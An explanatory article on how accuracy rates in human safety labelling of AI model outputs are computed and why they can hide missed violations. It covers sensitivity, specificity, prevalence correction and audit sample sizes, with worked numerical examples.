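# What headline accuracy rates measure in human labelling of model outputs for safety evaluation

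## How a labelling project arrives at an accuracy figure

Human labellers read an AI model's outputs and record whether each one breaks a safety policy. AI developers pay them for this work, often through contractors. The developers use the labels to estimate how often a model produces harmful content, to train filters, and to check automated judges, which are models that label other models' outputs in place of a person. A project commonly summarises the quality of its labels as a single percentage, such as "95% accurate".

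A labeller is a person who assigns a label, such as safe or unsafe, to an output under written guidelines. Scoring that person's work requires a second label to compare it with. The reference label is the one that the project treats as correct for this purpose; an expert may set it, or a majority vote, or a ruling on a disputed case. An unsafe output is an output that breaks the policy in force according to the reference label. Labelling accuracy is then a fraction:

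labelling accuracy = labels that match the reference label ÷ labels checked

An accuracy figure is simple to calculate, but its meaning depends on which labels the project checked and where the reference labels came from, and projects differ widely on both.

### One output on its way through a project

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a labelling project at Peking University in unusual detail. The researchers took provocative questions from earlier red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful answers out of a model), generated answers with Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and hired about 70 labellers through AIJet, a data-labelling company. In one example from their guideline, a user asks whether drinking and driving is illegal, and the model answers that it is but asks the user to drive slowly when doing it.

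Under the guideline, this answer is unsafe because it contains misinformation about law and safety. The guideline lists 14 categories of harm, and a labeller may mark an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Less obviously, an answer that gets the events of 6 January 2021 completely wrong is safe under the guideline, because the error has no bearing on safety, law or morality. A labeller who marked it unsafe would get a lower accuracy score even if they had not misread anything.

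One person, working quickly, assigns the first label, and working conditions vary. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found that 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those whose tasks had an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work.

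Finished labels then go through a second review. In the BeaverTails project, AIJet's own quality team checked every item in a batch, and the researchers then drew at least 10% of the batch and compared the labels with their own judgement. Finished labels that a project draws for a second check form an audit sample. The researchers accepted a batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels, and at least two of them had to inspect a batch before rejecting it. They did not require 100% agreement because they considered it unrealistic and commercially unviable for the contractor, and because it risked imposing their own biases on the labels. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a paper from a sibling project, describes the same rule.

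If the labeller marked the drink-driving answer safe and a reviewer disagrees, the label has to be adjudicated. An expert may decide, or the project may take a vote. Ji and colleagues let labellers at a later stage flag safety labels that looked wrong, and the research team re-examined the related data. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, 12 labellers judged whole conversations and the majority vote became the label. Where the vote was unsafe, a panel of language models then judged whether the model's response was harmful or only the user's message was, so part of the final labelling was automated. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those where adjudication applied, 34% used majority voting, 14% had skilled labellers, often experts,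 settle the labels by hand, and 46% did not report the method clearly or at all.

### Different quantities under one name

The BeaverTails project produced several percentages. Applicants had to score at least 90% on an entry test. The researchers' agreement with sampled labels reached 88–92%. Labellers agreed with one another on the safety label 81.68% of the time. In the first two weeks, the researchers accepted 0% of batches. A summary could present any of these as the labelling accuracy, although each is a percentage of something different.

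The entry test measured performance on questions with answers fixed in advance. Many projects continue such testing during the work by mixing in known-answer items, also called gold items, control tasks or test questions. The accuracy rate is then the share of correct answers to these items alone, and ordinary work is not counted. On Appen, a commercial labelling platform, the job owner supplies the reference label, according to the manual page *Quality Management*. The score therefore excludes any output without a label settled beforehand, including cases the owner found too hard to decide and new kinds of violation that emerged after the owner assembled the set.

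In an audit, an auditor or researcher checks a sample of finished labels, and the accuracy figure is the share they uphold, with their judgement as the reference label. Klie and colleagues calculate the error rate instead, dividing errors found by items inspected. The median error rate in the publications they reviewed was 6%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 94%. The auditor's judgement is not always independent of the first label. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's labelling platform, where auditors see the existing label and accept or reject it, which may incline them to accept.

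An audit sample can include only outputs with finished labels, so it leaves out any that an earlier filter removed or the labeller skipped. Labels that fail a check can also be left out. Meta's system marks labels that score below a threshold "REDO", returns them to the labeller, and excludes them from the data that researchers download. An audit of the downloaded labels therefore covers only work that has already passed a check, and does not measure the accuracy of first labels.

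Agreement is the share of items on which two or more labellers give the same label. It needs no reference label, so two labellers who make the same mistake count as a match. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes five reviewers who consistently agree but are all wrong because they share a misunderstanding. Agreement can be calculated only for items with more than one label. In the first release of BeaverTails, each of the 30,207 question-answer pairs went to a single labeller, so agreement can't be calculated for that set. Raw agreement also tends to be high when one label is much more common than the others. Researchers therefore often report chance-corrected measures, such as Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 (both covered later), which adjust for the agreement that guessing would produce. Klie and colleagues advise against reporting percentage agreement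 alone.

Some projects turn agreement into a score by treating the majority vote as the reference label. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, reports 93.89% "consistency" on severity levels between the model GPT-4o and the majority of its human labellers, each of whom had labelled 20 samples. This percentage is a score for an automated judge, although it looks like a score for human labellers. Toloka's *Majority vote*, from the manual of another labelling platform, warns that such scores can mislead. In its example, workers choose several categories for an image from a list of twenty, or report that the image did not load. Because their choices vary so much, a majority forms mostly on the tasks where everyone gave the default answer, and some of those workers may have clicked through without doing the task. The same could happen in safety labelling with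 the answer "safe" when nearly all outputs are harmless.

The batch acceptance rate is the share of batches that pass the client's checks, which use the client's reviewers' labels as the reference. This rate can differ widely from the agreement on individual labels. Ji and colleagues rejected every batch for a fortnight, although agreement in their checks started in the range of 60–70%. If every batch instead passed with exactly 90% agreement, the project could report 100% acceptance while its researchers disputed one in ten of the labels they sampled. The client does not individually check labels outside the sample, which pass or fail with their batch.

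Another percentage describes the content rather than the labels. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a Chinese technical document, defines a "sampling qualified rate" as the share of sampled items that contain none of 31 listed safety risks. A rate of 98% would mean that inspectors found a risk in 2% of the items, but it would not show how many risks they missed.

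### The two-by-two table

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error. A table comparing the labels with reference labels shows the two kinds separately. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Reference label: unsafe | Reference label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller marks unsafe | 12 | 10 (false alarms) | 22 |
| Labeller marks safe | 8 (missed violations) | 970 | 978 |
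| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A missed violation, or false negative, is an unsafe output that the labeller marks safe. A false alarm, or false positive, is a safe output that the labeller marks unsafe. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of outputs that are truly unsafe, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the labeller marks unsafe, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that the labeller marks safe, here 970 of 980, or about 99%. Labelling accuracy is the share of all outputs that the labeller marks correctly, here 12 + 970 of 1,000, or 98.2%.

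A reader who sees only the accuracy figure cannot work out the four counts used to calculate it. The 18 errors in the table could all have been missed violations, or all false alarms, and the accuracy would be the same.

Wang and colleagues scored 1,187 labelling jobs against auditors' labels. The labellers were classifying comments on social media posts, a task outside safety. When asked whether a comment offered emotional support, labellers working without AI assistance were 99.7% accurate. Their recall, the usual name for sensitivity in machine learning, was zero, because they identified none of the comments that auditors had put in that category. Such comments were so rare that missing them all, together with any false alarms, produced only three or four errors. Over all eight questions, accuracy was 96.3% and recall was 93.1%. The pooled recall hid the zero on emotional support because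 most of the "yes" answers came from two questions, on relevance and civility, where "yes" was the normal answer and labellers almost always gave it.

### How projects choose known-answer items

Labelling projects use known-answer items to screen out careless workers and teach the guideline, as well as to measure accuracy on ordinary work. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), which introduced a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot replies, reports that its researchers embedded "easy test questions" and rejected work that failed them. Easy questions are useful for catching workers who are not reading, but they are a poor guide to how the same workers handle borderline replies.

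Commercial platforms give similar advice. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends questions hard enough to test performance but "easy enough for those who are following the job instructions". It also suggests accepting more than one answer where the task is subjective, and asks that test questions be indistinguishable from the rest of the data, which may conflict with the other recommendations. According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, job owners can edit or disable questions after launch if they prove too ambiguous to be fair, and the platform then recalculates the scores of people who had answered them. This is reasonable, since nobody should lose work over a bad question. But the questions that many people miss are the most likely to be removed, so the remaining ones tend to be easier than the work they represent.

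The mix of correct answers in control tasks also differs from that in ordinary work. Appen advises using equal numbers of questions with "yes" and "no" as the correct answer. Toloka's *Control tasks balance* explains that if one answer is rarely correct in the control tasks, errors on it may go undetected. A balanced set is therefore better for finding missed violations than a random sample from a stream where 2% of outputs are unsafe.

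A labeller's score on known-answer items can differ from their accuracy on ordinary work. Suppose the labeller in the table above answered 100 known-answer items, half of them unsafe, with the same sensitivity and specificity. The expected score would be about 80%, compared with 98.2% on the ordinary work. If the known-answer items were easier than the ordinary ones, the score would be higher by an unknown amount. Sensitivity may also change when violations go from common to rare, which the experiments on rare cases address directly.

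Accuracy figures are also less certain when they are based on few answers. On Toloka, one rule sets a worker's skill value to the percentage of control questions they answered correctly, once they have answered three, so a skill of 100% may be based on only three answers.

### A vendor's published figures

Customers often see these figures in promotional material. *Scaling Generative AI Safety Through Human-Led Data Labeling*, a case study by the data-labelling vendor Claru, reports more than 241,000 safety annotations on text and video for an unnamed client, with "92%+" agreement on calibration items and a violation rate below 2%. Calibration items, Claru's term for items with known answers, made up 5% of the workflow. Labellers reviewed only outputs that had already passed the client's automated filter, which is a reasonable way to measure what the filter lets through.

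Claru also used 92% as the cutoff below which it pulled labellers for retraining. The published figure may be an average or the minimum this rule enforced. Claru does not say which, or what happened to labels from people who fell below the cutoff. The case study also does not give the number of calibration items that were violations, or the share of those that labellers caught.

The violation rate also depends on the labellers' sensitivity, for which there is no estimate. The rate comes from their own decisions, so each violation they miss lowers it, and the reported figure of below 2% covers only the violations they found. Claru also lists rates for five categories of harm, from 0.2% for self-harm to 0.8% for nudity, which add up to 2.2%. The total could still be below 2% if some outputs fell into two categories, or if the rates come from different periods or products, but the case study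 doesn't explain the difference.

### What a reader needs before interpreting the figure

The most useful figures to report are the four counts in the two-by-two table. If those aren't available, readers need the number of unsafe outputs among the labels checked and the number of those that labellers caught. If some categories of harm are much rarer than others, readers need both numbers for each category. A percentage alone cannot replace these counts, no matter how many labels it is based on.

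How the outputs reached the check matters nearly as much. BeaverTails started from red-team questions, so more than half of its pairs are labelled unsafe, while Claru's labellers saw only outputs that a filter had let pass. The same accuracy would mean different things in the two settings. Readers also need to know who set the reference labels, which version of the policy that person used, and whether they had already seen the label under review. The project should also report how it handled skipped outputs, failed batches and withdrawn test questions, since each of these can raise the figure without people labelling any better.

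Published research often leaves out how labels were checked. Of the publications with human annotation that Klie and colleagues examined, 18% reported an error rate and 9% mentioned control questions. When projects inspected a sample, the median sample size was 200 items, and the researchers found no publication that gave a statistical reason for the size it chose. They drew their collection from leading conferences and consider their results an optimistic estimate of general practice.

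## How a high accuracy rate can go with many missed unsafe outputs

Labelling accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common unsafe and safe outputs are:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

The formula comes from the two-by-two table, where a correct label is either a caught violation or a safe output marked safe. Multiplying the base rate by the sensitivity gives the caught violations as a share of all outputs checked. Multiplying the share of outputs that are safe by the specificity gives the safe outputs marked safe, and accuracy is the sum of the two. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives the same weighted average for patients and warns that an accuracy rate may not hold in a population where the disease is more or less common.

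If 1% of outputs are unsafe, sensitivity has a weight of 0.01 in the accuracy rate and specificity a weight of 0.99. A fall in sensitivity from 100% to zero would lower a labeller's accuracy by one percentage point, the same as a fall of about one point in specificity.

### Two labellers with the same score

Suppose a project checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

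| | Labeller A | Labeller B | Someone who marks everything safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Missed violations | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Measured violation rate | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0% |

A and B each make 80 errors, so they have the same accuracy, although A misses most of the violations and B misses none. Someone who marked every output safe without reading it would score only 0.2 points lower.

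Accuracy does put some limit on missed unsafe outputs, because every miss is an error. Sensitivity must therefore be at least 1 − (1 − accuracy) ÷ base rate. For A and B, this minimum is 20%. At 95% accuracy, a labeller would make 500 errors, five times the number of unsafe outputs, and could have missed every unsafe output. To guarantee a sensitivity of 90%, the project would need an accuracy of 99.9%. It would also need to know the base rate, which is often what it hired the labellers to estimate.

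Paid labelling has produced results like those in the last column. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, describes a project that paid people to sort websites for advertisers, from "general audience" to pornography. One worker marked almost every site as general audience. By comparing this worker's labels with those of nine others, Ipeirotis estimated that the worker got 99.9% of the general-audience sites right but recognised only 0.8% of the pornographic ones. In another example, he supposes that 85% of sites are for a general audience and 15% are pornographic. A worker who marks every site as general audience without looking then has an error rate of 15%, while one who looks and labels both kinds correctly 80% of the time has an error rate of 20%, so a project that dismissed people on their error rate would keep the worker who doesn't look.

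Automated filters can also have high accuracy while missing most toxic content. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic according to human labels. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but removed only about a third of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been 94.1% accurate. They are concerned that the Digital Services Act, a European law, requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation without specifying a measure, which lets each platform choose the one that suits it.

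### Correcting the measured violation rate

Developers who use labels to estimate the base rate would naturally take the share of outputs that the labeller marked unsafe. A marks 60 outputs unsafe, 40 correctly and 20 wrongly, which gives an estimate of 0.6%. B marks 180, which gives 1.8%. The true rate is 1%. A and B have identical accuracy, but their estimates differ by a factor of three.

The measured rate has two parts, the violations that the labeller catches and the safe outputs that they flag by mistake:

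measured rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives

measured rate = base rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They call the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The numerator subtracts the flags expected from false alarms, and dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for missed violations.

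With the right error rates, the calculation gives the true figure of 1% for both sets of labels. For A, it is (0.00598 + 0.998 − 1) ÷ (0.40 + 0.998 − 1), or 0.00398 ÷ 0.398. For B, it is (0.0180 + 0.9919 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.9919 − 1), or 0.0099 ÷ 0.9919.

Whether the measured violation rate is too high or too low depends on the base rate as well as the labeller. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the base rate at which the error changes direction for automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and the same algebra applies to people. A would overstate the violation rate if fewer than about 0.33% of outputs were unsafe, and understates it above that level. B overstates it at any base rate below 100%.

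A measured rate can also be right by accident. A labeller with 60 missed violations and 60 false alarms would report the correct rate of 1%, although more than half of their flags would be wrong. The correction recovers a total but cannot identify the 60 unsafe outputs that A marked safe, so a filter trained on A's labels would still learn from them as examples of safe text.

### Where the correction fails

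The correction depends on accurate error rates, and at a low base rate it is very sensitive to specificity. A's measured rate is 0.6%. If A's true specificity were 100%, every flag would be genuine and the corrected rate would be 1.5%. If it were 99.4%, false alarms alone would account for the flags and the corrected rate would be about zero. The assumed sensitivity also affects the result, since using 20% instead of 40% doubles the estimate from 1% to 2%.

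Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the uncertainty when a project has estimated both error rates from a separate check:

variance = [m(1 − m)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/u + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/s] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here m is the measured rate among n outputs, p is the corrected rate, Se is the sensitivity estimated from u unsafe items, and Sp is the specificity estimated from s safe items. When p is small, multiplying the sensitivity term by p² makes it nearly zero, but multiplying the specificity term by (1 − p)² barely changes it. Suppose the project estimated A's error rates from 50 unsafe and 500 safe items. The corrected rate of 1% would have a standard error of about 0.56 percentage points, and more than three quarters of the variance would come from the specificity term.

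Medical surveys have the same problem. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the specificity figure is based on only 32 people without HIV, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

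A survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, caused a public dispute in 2020 for a similar reason. Of 3,330 people, 50 (1.5%) tested positive. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) first assume a known specificity of 99.5% and sensitivity of 80%, and estimate an infection rate of 1.3% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. They then use the test's validation data, in which 2 of 401 known negative samples tested positive. This gives a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection rate, so the data are consistent with almost no infections in the county.

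Surveying more people doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a test's error rates. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) considers a Spanish survey of 61,075 people and assumes that 5% tested positive. The test's published specificity was 100%, with a confidence interval reaching down to 96.5%. At the published sensitivity of 82.1%, the corrected rate would be 6.1% if specificity were 100% and 1.9% if it were 96.5%. In a labelling project, more ordinary labels would likewise reduce only the first term of the variance. The other two shrink only when the project checks labellers on more items with reliable reference labels. A project without enough of these items can at least report how its estimate changes under different error rates, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam,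 2026) does for Pinterest.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index. For A it is 0.398, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by about two and a half. When the index is zero, the labeller flags unsafe and safe outputs equally often, so the labels carry no information about the base rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites earlier epidemiological work in which the corrected estimate could have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

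The correction can't scale up a measured rate of zero. If someone with A's error rates labelled 300 outputs and flagged none, the formula would return −0.5%. For a labeller who marks everything safe, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, ran into this problem with an automated check that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A project can report negative estimates as zero, but a reader could then mistake the zero for evidence that there were no violations.

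Reporting an upper bound on the violation rate is more informative. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe Facebook policies for which between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 items break the rules. On many days, labellers find no violations in the sample. The researchers therefore report an upper bound, with a 97.5% probability that the true rate is no higher. But their model treats the human labels as correct, so the bound does not account for violations that labellers read and marked safe.

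### Averages over categories and severities

All the calculations so far use one sensitivity for every kind of violation. In practice, a labeller may recognise graphic violence at once and have no idea that a drug dose is dangerous. Suppose A's 100 unsafe outputs fall into three categories, again with invented numbers:

| Category | Unsafe outputs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
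|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 30 | 27 | 3 | 10 | 99.9% | 90% |
| Harassment | 30 | 12 | 18 | 5 | 99.8% | 40% |
| Dangerous medical advice | 40 | 1 | 39 | 5 | 99.6% | 2.5% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 99.2% | 40% |

A misses 39 of the 40 outputs with dangerous medical advice. The overall sensitivity of 40% doesn't show this. Neither does A's accuracy for the category, which is high because most of the 10,000 outputs contain no medical advice and A correctly doesn't flag them. The mean of the three category accuracies is 99.7%, higher than A's overall accuracy, because each category counts only its own errors against all 10,000 outputs. A project could raise the mean further by adding categories that almost never occur.

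The correction can also be wrong because A's sensitivity differs between categories. Suppose a new version of the model still produces 100 unsafe outputs in 10,000, but 80 are now dangerous medical advice, with 10 in each of the other categories. A's sensitivity within each category stays the same, so A catches about 15 violations and, with 20 false alarms, reports a rate of 0.35%. Correcting that rate with the old overall sensitivity of 40% gives about 0.4%. The developer would conclude that violations had fallen by more than half, although the total had not changed and A was missing more of them because most were now in the category where its sensitivity is lowest.

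Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend separate error rates for each group when the rates differ, and note that rates from a validation study must also hold in the population under study. Fiedler finds that applying the same error rates to two models can reverse the result of comparing them. Estimating separate rates requires enough unsafe items in every category, and these are hardest to find for the rarest harms.

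Enforcement on social media is uneven across categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderation on Reddit removed 4.86% of rule-breaking comments in 2016–2017 and 10.54% in 2020. Pornography and bigotry were among the kinds that moderators removed most often, while politically inflammatory comments and misogyny were among those most likely to stay up. These removal rates don't measure labellers' sensitivity, because moderators may never have seen many of the comments, but they show how far an overall figure can be from the figures for particular harms.

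An accuracy rate can also hide how severe the missed outputs are. If a labeller misses 5 of the 100 unsafe outputs, accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points whether those outputs are mild insults or could get someone killed.

### What the alternatives conceal

Several other measures distinguish A from B, though plain accuracy does not. The weighted error here gives each missed violation the same weight as ten false alarms, a ratio chosen for illustration.

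| | Labeller A | Labeller B | Someone who marks everything safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69.9% | 99.6% | 50% |
| Precision | 67% | 56% | undefined |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Weighted error | 620 | 80 | 1,000 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals the accuracy a labeller would have if half the outputs were unsafe, so a labeller who marks everything safe scores 50%, the same as random guessing. But it understates the effect of false alarms when violations are rare. Gelman and Carpenter give the standard example of a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a disease that 1% of people have. Only 16% of those who test positive are ill. In a set of 10,000 outputs with 100 unsafe ones, a labeller with these error rates would catch 95 of the unsafe outputs, raise 495 false alarms, and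 report a violation rate of 5.9% instead of 1%. The average also hides which kind of error a labeller makes. In the same set, a labeller who misses 10 violations and raises no false alarms gets the same 95% score as one who misses none and raises 990 false alarms.

Wei and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity together with precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe. The two figures would have revealed the weakness of their keyword filter, which had a precision of 58% and a sensitivity of 33%. They also show whether a system flags too much or too little. Wei and colleagues warn that a report loses this information if it gives only a combined score, such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

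Precision depends on the base rate, as the formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* makes clear:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

With B's error rates, precision would be about 93% if 10% of outputs were unsafe and 11% if 0.1% were. A reader comparing two projects on precision could therefore mistake a difference in their outputs for a difference in their labellers. Sensitivity avoids this problem but takes a lot of work to estimate, because someone has to search the outputs marked safe for the few violations among them. Both measures can still hide poor labelling in one category if the project pools results across categories.

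Plain accuracy treats every mistake as equal. A severity-weighted error instead multiplies the number of missed violations by a weight and adds the number of false alarms. A project can set a higher weight for more serious harms, so the result depends on policy choices. With a weight of 1, A and B tie at 80. With a weight above about 165, marking all 10,000 outputs unsafe would give a lower total than A's work. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether it came from a few serious misses or hundreds of false alarms.

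Weighting violations by severity also requires someone to rate each one, and *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) points out that this takes a severity measure for every type of violation. The paper also says that prevalence cannot measure some severe but rare problems, such as threats to child safety. If none of these violations appear in the sample, weighting cannot account for them.

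Ipeirotis proposes another cost-based score, which measures how much can be learned about the true category from a label. The chief executive of AdSafe, an online-advertising company, labelled sites so strictly that his error rate would have been 73% in one worked example. But most of his errors followed a fixed pattern, so someone who knew the pattern could work out the true category from most of his labels. He would score well, while a worker who gave every site the same label would score zero. A high score is little evidence that the labels are correct as they stand, however, and a project that used his without reversing the errors would still be using wrong labels.

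### When a single rate is enough

Plain accuracy is still useful. A project can estimate it from one random sample of finished labels, without searching for rare violations or agreeing on weights. It also quickly reveals some kinds of careless work. Someone who chose labels at random would score about 50% on the 10,000 outputs, and a labeller who misunderstood a common type of safe output would lose many points. Accuracy can't reveal a labeller who marks everything safe, but a balanced set of known-answer items would.

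Accuracy separates the labellers well on a balanced set. If half the outputs were unsafe, A would score 69.9% and B 99.6%. BeaverTails is close to balanced, with more than half of its question-answer pairs labelled unsafe. If missed violations and false alarms are also about equally harmful, the error rate is proportional to the total harm from mistakes, and a more elaborate measure would rank the labellers in the same order.

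*Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a paper on antibody tests, treats accuracy at the actual base rate as the natural baseline aim. It argues that people being tested care most about getting a correct result, and that a test with exceptional sensitivity can still be wrong half the time when the disease is rare. The same objection applies to a safety labeller who catches every violation by flagging half of all outputs. But this argument treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad, and a developer looking for rare and dangerous outputs usually has reason to count a miss more heavily.

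## What an audit sample can and cannot establish

The share of wrong labels that auditors find in a simple random sample of finished labels estimates the error rate in the whole set. Labellers A and B from the invented example of 10,000 outputs each have an error rate of 0.8%. Suppose auditors check 500 of A's labels and find 4 errors. Their estimate is 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.0%. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. An audit of B's labels would on average give the same result, even though about 3 of A's 4 errors would be missed violations and all 4 of B's would be false alarms.

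Small audits have wide margins of error. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that if 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points and a sample of 200 has a margin of about 2.75. The sample of 200 would therefore be compatible with error rates from about 2% to 8%.

Klie and colleagues recommend the exact Clopper–Pearson interval over the textbook formula, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. The textbook formula performs poorly when errors are rare, and if the sample contains no errors it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the whole batch is free of errors. Klie and colleagues also adjust for the size of the batch, because auditors don't check the same label twice. A sample of 400 labels leaves less uncertainty about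 a batch of 1,000 than about a batch of a million.

### When the sample contains no errors

A clean sample still allows for some errors in the rest of the set. If the true error rate is p, a randomly chosen label is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

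(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples larger than 30. Some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and the paper warns that an event missing from a series can still happen.

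| Labels checked, no errors found | Exact upper bound on the error rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a labeller who marks everything safe has an error rate of exactly 1%, so an upper bound of 1% barely rules that labeller out. A random sample of 100 of their labels would contain no errors about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors, ten times as many as a bound of 1%.

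### How much a random audit reveals about sensitivity

Only the unsafe outputs in a sample provide information about sensitivity. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 random outputs contain about 10. If the labeller caught all 10, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on sensitivity is 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%. A labeller who misses a quarter of all unsafe outputs has a slightly more than 5% chance of catching all 10.

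The number of unsafe outputs in the sample also varies by chance. Most samples of 1,000 would contain between 4 and 17. If a sample contained 4 and the labellers caught all of them, the result would support only the claim that their sensitivity is at least 47%.

| Sensitivity to be shown | Unsafe outputs needed, all caught | Random outputs at a 1% base rate | Random outputs at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
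| 74% | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume the labeller catches every unsafe output in the sample. If the labeller misses one, showing a sensitivity of 90% would require 46 unsafe outputs instead of 29, or about 4,600 random outputs at a base rate of 1%.

### Checking the outputs labelled safe

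A project can use its existing labels to choose a better audit sample. Suppose annotators marked 60 outputs unsafe and 9,940 safe. Auditors can check all 60 unsafe labels and find that 40 are correct. They can then spend the rest of their time on the outputs labelled safe, because any violations the annotators missed must be among them.

Suppose auditors check 1,000 of the 9,940 outputs that A labelled safe and find 6 missed violations. This scales up to about 60 among all 9,940, with a 95% interval from about 22 to 130. Since A caught 40 violations, A's estimated sensitivity is 40 ÷ (40 + 60), or 40%, with an interval from about 24% to 65%. A simple random audit of about the same size would contain about 10 unsafe outputs. If A had caught 4 of them, the estimate would also be 40%, but the interval would be wider, from 12% to 74%.

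The design helps much less with a good labeller. If auditors confirmed B's 100 correct flags and found no violations in 1,000 of the outputs B marked safe, the full set marked safe could still contain about 29 missed violations. The lower bound on B's sensitivity would then be 77%, only slightly better than the 74% from a simple random audit.

Lawyers call this check an elusion test. They use it when searching large document collections for material relevant to a case, and the elusion rate is the share of relevant documents among those the search rejected. *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (e-Discovery Team, 2012) describes a version in which the reviewer chooses the highest acceptable elusion rate, perhaps as a fraction of the base rate, and calculates how many rejected documents to check. The search passes if none of them is relevant. For safety labels at a base rate of 1%, an elusion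 rate below 0.1% would mean a sensitivity of about 90% or more, and passing would require checking about 3,000 outputs labelled safe and finding no unsafe ones.

Courts have required such tests. Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan in which the court ordered the plaintiff to redo part of its document production and conduct elusion testing. The decision, published by FindLaw, reports that the company sampled 2,397 documents from a rejected set of 590,706 and found two more responsive ones. The elusion rate was below 0.1%, but it implies about 490 missed documents in the full set, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 1,800.

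Lee and Podolny point out in *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* that whether an elusion rate is low enough depends on how common the relevant items are. A's elusion rate is 60 in 9,940, or 0.6%, but A misses 60% of violations. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs had been unsafe, a labeller with the same elusion rate could have caught about 95% of them. A project that reports an elusion rate should therefore also report how many violations its labellers found.

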